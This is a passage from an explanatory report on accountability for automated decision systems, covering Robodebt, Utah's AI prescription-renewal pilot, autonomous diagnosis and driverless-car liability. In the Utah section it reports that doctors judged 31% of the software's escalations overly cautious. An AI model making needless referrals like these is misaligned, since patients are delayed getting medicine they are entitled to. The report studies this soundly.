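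After its own disciplinary process, the public service announced in September 2024 that 12 current and former officials, two of them former heads of departments, had together breached its code of conduct 97 times. It could fine or demote only those it still employed. The Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow formal disciplinary declarations against people who had left.

A tribunal, an ombudsman, a court, a Royal Commission and an anti-corruption body all served as forums in Bovens's sense, asking officials to explain themselves. But the tribunal could correct only single cases, an official deceived the Ombudsman, and the later inquiries came after the harm. The personal consequences were mostly damaged reputations and, for a few people, workplace discipline. Automation did not cause these failures of accountability, since the paperwork showed who had known what, yet the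 findings on the six people came more than six years after averaging ended.

### When a computer's output counts as a decision

A person can usually appeal only if somebody has made a decision. Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 deals with this through a legal fiction. Section 6A lets the secretary, the department's top official, arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each decision as the secretary's own. Australia's migration law has a similar rule.

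This helps someone like Maya, because the department can't avoid an appeal by arguing that only a computer was involved. It also makes an official answerable, at least formally. However, the secretary may never have heard of Maya, and treating the result as the secretary's decision doesn't make the calculation lawful. If a statute requires the decision-maker to be satisfied that a debt exists, the legal fiction doesn't ensure that anyone has considered the evidence.

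*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows what can happen without such a rule. The tax office told Pintarich by letter that a lump sum, including interest, would settle his tax debt. An official had produced the letter by entering details into a template. Pintarich borrowed money and paid the sum, but the office then told him he still owed interest because nobody had decided to waive it.

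Two of the three Federal Court judges agreed with the office. They held that a decision normally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had never considered whether to waive the interest, so the letter did not record a decision. The third judge, Kerr, dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how technology has changed the way governments decide, and that people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them.

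Kerr seems to have the better argument. Under the majority's test, the less anyone thinks about a case, the less likely it is that the agency has made a decision. An agency could then disown a letter that favours the citizen, and might also argue that the citizen cannot challenge an unfavourable automated result. By contrast, the European Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that the result of a calculation could itself be a decision.

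The majority had reason to be cautious, because a typing error shouldn't necessarily commit the state to giving up a large sum. But the law can deal with that by letting agencies correct obvious mistakes while protecting people who have already relied on them.

### Where reform stands

The Royal Commission made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for them, with a clear way to seek review, plain-language notices on departments' websites, and published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine. The second was that the government consider giving some body the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

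The government agreed to consider both, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported, and the Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In April 2026 an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained that nothing had changed. It described newer programmes in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. If the system applies a bad rule, the new assessment could repeat the mistake.

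Other reforms have gone further. The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The anti-corruption body reports that the government has carried out the recommendations on preparing budget proposals and answering the Ombudsman. Carney thinks the reforms have restored adequate ways for individuals to correct mistakes but have neglected harm that affects thousands of people in the same way. He suggests new regulators and checks that don't depend on a complaint. Robodebt supports his argument, because it continued even after people won individual appeals.

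### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said the Royal Commission's key message was that there should have been a human in the loop. Whether that would have helped depends on what the person would have been allowed to check.

Suppose an officer had to approve Maya's debt but saw only her annual income, the average and the resulting claim. The officer could confirm that $26,000 divided by 26 is $1,000 and that the software had followed the rule. Even a careful officer would catch typing errors but approve nearly every false debt. Some phases of the scheme did involve people. BTW Media notes that it began with a manual phase in 2015 and that more staff took part after the online phase, but averaging continued until 2019.

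Michigan's unemployment agency had similar problems with MiDAS, software it used to accuse people of benefit fraud between 2013 and 2015, in some cases after spreading their earnings evenly over a period. A review of 22,427 fully automated cases found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. A fuller review found error rates of 85% in 40,195 fully automated cases and 44% in 22,589 cases with some human involvement. Human involvement may therefore have reduced errors, although the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways, and a 44% error rate is still terrible. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement.

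An officer following the old Australian procedure would have seen from Maya's payroll records that her wages stopped in December, and would have closed the file. The old procedure would also have limited the number of debts, because a department with enough staff for 20,000 reviews a year could not have made 783,000 assessments. Requiring such an inquiry before every debt would probably have prevented most of the harm.

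Having an officer review each debt would not have made averaging lawful. When an employer had closed and the payslips were lost, officers could still fall back on an average, and the resulting debt would have had the same legal defect. An officer who recognised the defect could have refused to approve one claim, but only someone more senior could have suspended the rule for everyone else.

The ministers and senior officials who had the legal warning before launch were best placed to do that. A published impact assessment of the kind Canada requires might have made the warning harder to disregard, if the department had answered honestly. As soon as the tribunal rejected an averaged debt, the department could have stopped issuing them until a court had settled the question. At 20,000 letters a week, tens of thousands more people received the same unlawful calculation with each month of delay.

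## Autonomous medicine: removing the doctor in stages

Australia's welfare department removed its officers' inquiries while multiplying its assessments. The US state of Utah is more cautious in letting software renew prescriptions. Doctors check every case at first and are due to check fewer as evidence builds up. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the pilot on 6 January and described it as the country's first state-approved programme of its kind. Doctronic, a New York start-up, supplies the software.

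When a prescription for a long-term condition runs out of refills, someone must authorise more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes how Doctronic's software does this. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and whether the drug is working. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan.

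A case goes to a doctor if it is complex, if the patient's answers suggest that the drug is causing problems, or if the records conflict, such as when Surescripts shows a newer dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists are told that an AI system issued the renewal.

### What the state waived

Utah law reserves the decision to renew a prescription for licensed professionals, but a 2024 statute lets the state suspend such rules for a limited test. Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division will not act against the company for unlicensed practice as long as it keeps to the contract. The division also promises not to discipline doctors whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. This is fair to doctors who had no control over the decision, but it means a prescription may name a doctor who never read the patient's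 file.

A state can waive only its own rules. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on the FDA's position, which could change.

### A threshold made of drug names

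The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins and allergy pills to antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less clear-cut than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the memo counts kidney tests among the information relevant to it.

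Surescripts shows what a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show test results or whether a hospital doctor recently stopped the drug. The Office considered requiring access to each patient's full medical record, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share it or to accept a free telehealth appointment. It argued that doctors and pharmacists often have no more information when they approve refills. Doctors covering for colleagues approve queues of refill requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on their own records. By one estimate, 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring the full record could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The memo concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist sees the customer and because past test results matter most in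 long-term illness.

In May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards criticised particular drugs, the Office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs from the list. It also proposed that patients on three blood thinners answer questions about bleeding, other medicines and planned surgery before every refill. Any "yes" would go to a doctor, and patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. The proposal does not name ticagrelor, which was in the same class on the original list.

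A list of drugs is a cruder threshold than Canada's 169-point questionnaire, but it's much easier to argue about. A pharmacist can object to flecainide without challenging an answer about the overall stakes. The list still includes little information about the patient, and a drug that is safe for most people may be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys.

### What 250 clean cases can show

The agreement removes the doctor in three phases:

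| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Only Phase 1 keeps a human in the loop. In Phase 2, a doctor who spots a mistake can call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

Suppose doctors find nothing wrong in Phase 1. If a share *p* of the system's renewals is wrong, the chance of *n* correct ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

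(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small. After 250 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 renewals a year would get 1,200 wrong. Another 1,000 clean cases, taken alone, would lower the bound to 0.3%. Showing that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is wrong would take about 30,000 clean cases.

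This bound assumes that the reviewers notice every error, but automation bias makes them likely to miss some. If they notice only a share *d* of the errors, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), so it rises from 1.2% to 2.4% if they miss half.

The bound also describes the average renewal, but mistakes with some drugs can do much more harm than mistakes with others. If ten of the 250 patients take blood thinners and all ten renewals are right, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26%. Early coverage, including Medical Economics (2026), described a stricter test in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes on the list, that would have meant 2,250 cases, including 250 in the class that contains the blood thinners. The signed agreement requires only 250 patients in total.

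Monthly sampling, like Dayos's audits, can miss rare errors. If the system gets two of a month's 2,000 renewals wrong and doctors review 5%, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the mistakes. Reviewing every blood thinner renewal and fewer allergy pill renewals would make better use of the same doctors' time.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no minimum scores. A second company, Legion Health, must meet minimum scores in its pilot for renewing psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. If each disagreement were an error, the true error rates could be as high as about 3.6% and 1.6%.

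### The first results

Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the doctor asked for more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate.

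The second review could only improve the score, because it covered only the cases where the first doctor had hesitated. A second doctor might also have questioned some of the renewals the first approved. Neither figure would meet Legion's 98%. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. This is a reasonable answer, because if doctors often disagree among themselves, even a perfect system could fail a 98% test. A better test would have several doctors decide the right answer without seeing the software's, and then score the software and an ordinary doctor against it.

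The software did not approve the other 28% of requests. Doctors thought 31% of the clinical escalations were overly cautious. A needless referral wastes time, but that is usually better than a dangerous renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may be sensible, but the clean cases collected before the change would be weaker evidence about the new version, so the count should start again for the kinds of request that the change affects.

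About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor or, at most, moderate. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office thought the guardrails made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

Seven months in, the pilot was still in Phase 1, so a doctor had approved every renewal. The results show how good the software's recommendations are when a doctor reviews them, but nobody had yet tested the software without that review. Fierce Healthcare also says Phase 2 checks 10% of cases, while the agreement requires checking all of them. With 1,000 patients, a 10% check would mean 100 reviews, and finding no errors would put the upper bound on the error rate at 3% instead of 0.3%.

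Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. In March, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, and it announced outside evaluators along with its next round of pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

### The doctors' objections

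On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision, in which a doctor looks for side effects and adjusts doses. Patients who refill without reassessment, they argued, may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

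The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, and patients had to see a clinician at regular intervals. These points answer the call for an immediate suspension better than they answer the objection to the later phases. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

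The American College of Physicians argued that agreement between the software and its reviewers in those phases does not by itself establish that the software is safe to use alone. The reviewers judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention a new kidney disease and the software asks the wrong question, the reviewer may approve the same bad renewal, and the case will count as agreement. Finding such errors requires information from elsewhere, such as medical records or a later check on the patient's health.

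John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that patients are at risk whenever clinical decisions lack appropriate physician oversight. The main reply is that patients are also at risk when they can't get their medicine. The memo cites an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking medication as prescribed. With some drugs the danger is immediate. Suddenly stopping a blood thinner, for example, can lead to a stroke. This harm belongs in *c*, the cost of review and delay in the review rule from the discussion of Singapore's 2020 framework. For a patient with no doctor and no medicine left, *c* may be larger than the risk of a wrong renewal.

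The national figure is far higher than the number of deaths this pilot could prevent. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting prescriptions, which includes being unable to afford them. If that friction also accounted for 30% of the deaths, it would cause 37,500 a year. Utah has about 1% of the US population, so around 375 of those deaths would occur there, and easier renewals could prevent only some of them. Saving even a few dozen lives would matter a great deal, but after three months the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases.

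### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and must protect the state agencies from any claims. Patients keep every legal remedy they had against the company. Because Doctronic reports to the Office each month and the Office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, the Office is a forum in Bovens's sense.

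In its own terms of service, however, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office objected that the company was in practice exercising clinical judgement. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot, and its later presentation lists changes to the terms that clarify liability.

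According to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Such a policy matters most for a start-up, which might otherwise go bankrupt after one serious claim. But liability insurance covers only what the insured party is liable for, so a $1 million policy would be worth little to a patient whose claim was limited to $200. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, notes that courts have not yet worked out how liability applies, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

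### The eye test that needs no eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that can diagnose diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without a doctor. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. Without a specialist having to interpret the images, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

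Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the software on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no previous experience of eye photography took the images. An independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes. Of the 819 people with complete results, the software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The margin of error put the detection rate between about 82% and 91%, so the true rate could have been below the target.

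At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the system finds 87 and misses 13. Of the 900 without the disease, it refers 84 needlessly and clears 816. The 13 missed cases make up about 1.6% of all the patients it clears. That is tolerable partly because the damage usually develops slowly and the next test may catch it, and partly because many people with diabetes skip the specialist examination. The FDA also limited the system to adults not previously diagnosed with retinopathy.

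The trial provided stronger evidence than Utah has so far. It had fixed targets and outside graders, who worked from better images than the software received, and it finished before the product went on sale. Utah is collecting evidence from patients who are already using the service, and Doctronic's doctors have judged the software using information the software gave them. However, a trial of renewals would be harder to design, because two competent doctors may disagree about whether to renew a drug, while a detailed retinal image usually settles whether there is disease.

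The company behind IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended, and carries malpractice insurance. Without that commitment, a family doctor who cannot read retinal images would have good reason to refuse the device. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and insure against it.

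Regulators have since slowly approved more autonomous systems. The FDA cleared two more for diabetic eye disease, EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. In Europe, Oxipit's ChestLink obtained certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist. It refers an X-ray to a person unless its confidence is high.

### Why regulators accepted automation

Under a matrix of harms, medicine would typically require a human in the loop. Regulators accepted automation anyway because they approved it for single tasks, such as detecting one disease or renewing prescriptions for a fixed list of drugs. A narrow task has results that evaluators can count. Excluding the most dangerous drugs and the highest-risk patients reduces the harm from each error, and staged testing limits how often errors can occur. Patients can then claim against an insured company for the mistakes that remain. Insurance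 cannot replace the other safeguards, because compensation does not undo an injury such as a stroke.

Utah is now applying this approach to a harder task. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. The app offers only creams and other treatments for the skin, excludes severe cases, and chooses only from pre-approved treatment plans. Doctors approve the prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500 patients, they review prescriptions daily after the app has issued them, and after that they check a weekly sample. If doctors found no errors in the first stage, the error rate could still be as high as 3% by the 3/*n* rule, more than twice Doctronic's bound. That is defensible for a cream that at worst irritates the skin, but less so if the app mistakes a more serious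 condition for acne.

Mello warns of scope creep, in which approving AI for one use quickly leads to a much larger role than anyone first imagined. Pavelle hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes once the system has proved safe. The state has asked its medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. A good record with blood pressure tablets would be weak evidence for any of these, because the drugs, the patients and the likely mistakes would all differ.

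## Driverless cars: who answers when there is no driver

A doctor can check a prescription renewal before it reaches the pharmacy because the patient can usually wait, but nobody has time to approve each steering decision in a car travelling at 40 miles an hour. Companies that test self-driving cars have therefore usually put a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary, which places the human over the loop.

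### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with a safety driver on board killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added its own experimental driving system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported its conclusions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

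The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before it hit her, KQED reported from the preliminary findings. At 40 miles an hour, a car covers about 107 metres in that time, and an alert driver can usually stop in about 36. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's design also made no allowance for jaywalkers, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. It identified a bicycle moving in front of the car 1.2 seconds before impact, too late for the car to stop.

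Volvo's own emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving, to prevent erratic behaviour. Uber relied on the operator to brake instead, but had not designed the system to alert her, as Connecticut Public (2018) reported.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been driving alone for about 19 minutes. Police concluded that she was watching a television show on her phone. She told investigators that she had been looking at the driving system's display and had not used her phones until she called 911.

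The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator, but managers rarely looked at the footage.

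In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine and the company behind it by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Memex's *Moral crumple zones* quotes Elish's statement that the crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" and applies it to Uber's safety driver.

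Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The flight's autopilot disconnected in mid-air, leaving the pilots with a confusing situation, and the plane hit the sea just over four minutes later. Elish's idea is close to the "liability sponge", the caseworker who signs 200 benefit decisions a day, but puts more emphasis on how the operator comes to be blamed in accounts of an accident, including press coverage.

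Vasquez fits the description only in part. She could have braked, and the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. She had more control than a caseworker with two minutes for each file. But she couldn't control the disabled braking, the missing alert, the empty seat beside her or the software's failure to recognise jaywalkers. Uber chose all of those, and it could have predicted that someone watching a car drive itself for hours would stop paying attention. Her conviction therefore seems a fair judgement on her own conduct, but as an account of who was to blame for Herzberg's death, it leaves out most of the people who made the decisions.

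### A driver, a car company and a jury

Many people now own cars that need the same kind of supervision. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, warns that supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

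On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with its Level 2 system, Autopilot, switched on. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) describes the crash. Autopilot limited the car to 45 miles an hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither warned him nor braked. It ran through the junction and struck the SUV, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

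McGee admitted that stopping at signs was his job and that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. In its manual, Tesla told drivers to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, and to pay full attention while using it. However, the company let them switch it on almost anywhere, including the two-lane country road where McGee crashed.

Tesla also had evidence that McGee wasn't supervising the car. In three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car shut Autopilot off because he had ignored its warnings. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot back on. Tesla recorded this but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. Tesla should have judged the risk as if nobody were supervising his car.

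In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the award against Tesla was as follows:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation to Benavides Leon's estate | $19.5 million |
| Compensation to Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$242.6 million** |

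The compensation is Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they don't depend on the victims' losses in the same way.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that August. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

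The victims' lawyers had argued that the car should have had three more features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The Chamber replies in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that none of these was standard in 2019 and that no car on sale would have prevented the crash. It adds that braking for objects beside the road could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. The Chamber argues that companies will add fewer safety features if a company has to pay because it added one and not three more.

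The point about braking is a good one, since a car that stops for every parked vehicle would be dangerous. The case for the other two features is stronger. After an earlier fatal Tesla crash, the NTSB had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. General Motors already sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and monitored the driver's eyes. Still, the two features might not have saved Benavides Leon. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that disabling Autopilot would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone and crashed in an ordinary car.

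Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla when the jury put more of the blame on the driver, McGee. This confuses compensation with punishment. McGee's larger share of the fault limits how much compensation Tesla owes, but a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if someone else behaved worse. It is harder to say whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to justify punitive damages under Florida law, and the appeal court may well disagree with the jury.

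Whatever the court decides about the money, dividing the fault suits a supervised system better than what happened in Tempe. McGee still bears most of the blame, but the company is also responsible for how it designed his role. Neither victim had bought the car or agreed to its warnings, and if only the driver had been held responsible, they could have recovered only what McGee could pay.

### Britain's answer: name a company in advance

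Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car qualifies as self-driving only if nobody needs to monitor it so they can intervene immediately. McGee's Tesla and Uber's Volvo would both have failed that test. The Act also restricts marketing that could make drivers think an ordinary car can drive itself, which would make a name like "Autopilot" risky.

Every authorised car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which answers for how the car drives. If the car breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine this company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* notes that ministers can also order the company to give redress to road users, even for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Withholding safety information from the regulator or giving it false information can be a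 crime, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

Some authorised cars will still have a person at the controls, whom the Act calls the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge will be immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it runs a red light, they won't get penalty points. They will still have to insure the car, keep it roadworthy and make sure that children wear seat belts.

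The user's immunity can end during a journey. Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while its user answers emails, and it reaches roadworks it can't handle. It issues a *transition demand*, a warning that the user must take over within a set period. During that period the car has to keep driving safely, and the user remains immune. Once the period ends, the user is responsible in the same way as an ordinary driver, whether or not they have taken the wheel.

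Giving the user too little time to take control could create another moral crumple zone. Someone who looks up from an email needs time to notice the lane closure, the lorry alongside and the car's speed. The Act addresses this by requiring the car to give the user enough time to prepare and take control, and to cope safely if the user never responds, for example because they have fainted. Uber's test car had no such fallback when its operator failed to act.

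If a car needs no user, as with a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with breakdowns and other problems. Under a 2018 law, victims can claim against the car's insurer without proving that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This means a pedestrian can get paid without hiring a software expert, and any dispute about the cause is between the insurer and the manufacturer, which can afford experts.

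The Act therefore closes much of what Matthias called the responsibility gap by specifying in advance who will answer if something goes wrong. It doesn't guarantee that anyone will be morally to blame. If an authorised car kills a cyclist and its maker was honest and careful, there may be nobody to prosecute, though the family would have compensation and an investigation.

Ministers must also publish safety principles under which authorised cars will be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That standard is higher than the average driver's level of safety, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted.

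Most of this is not yet in operation. *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) reported in late July that much of the Act still depended on further regulations. The part on permits for automated passenger services, such as robotaxis, took effect on 15 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). The government aims to have self-driving cars on the roads by 2027 (Highways News, *Government launches Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*).

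### Tickets in California and deposits in Singapore

California had driverless taxis on its streets before police could ticket them. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777 has let police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must send the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend a company's permit.

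The notice carries no fine of its own. A small fine would hardly affect a company of Waymo's size, though leaving it out may seem lenient to a driver who has just paid one for the same U-turn. The regulator can see whether cars across the state are making the same mistake, and one software update can correct it in every car. This works only if the regulator acts on the pattern.

Under rules made in 2017, a company in Singapore needs authorisation from the Land Transport Authority before starting a trial, and the authority can limit where and how the vehicles run. The company must also have liability insurance or deposit at least S$1.5 million with the authority. When the authority chose companies to run autonomous shuttles in Punggol in 2025, it planned to start with safety operators on board. The deposit ensures that some money is available for a victim even if a start-up fails, although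 a single death or serious injury could cost far more, as the Florida award shows.

### What the crash data show

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
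|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | −82% |
| An injured pedestrian | About 93 | About 7 | −93% |
| An injured cyclist | About 65 | About 9 | −86% |

These counts include every such crash, whoever was at fault. Waymo did least well at avoiding rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. That makes sense, because a careful car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it, though a car that brakes unexpectedly can also cause such a crash.

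Luck could have a large influence on a count of only about three serious crashes, but it doesn't explain the difference from human drivers. A count as low as three would still be just about plausible if the true average for that distance were nearly nine, and even nine would be 85% fewer than the human figure.

Waymo chose the method and has a stake in the result. But companies have to report their crashes to the federal government, and Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in a peer-reviewed journal, describes an earlier version of the analysis.

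IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an independent check. The researchers reviewed federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

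A comparison with human drivers can mislead. About a third of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury-crash rate to compensate. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse than they are. It also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow, so they are weak evidence of how safe the cars would be on freeways or in snow.

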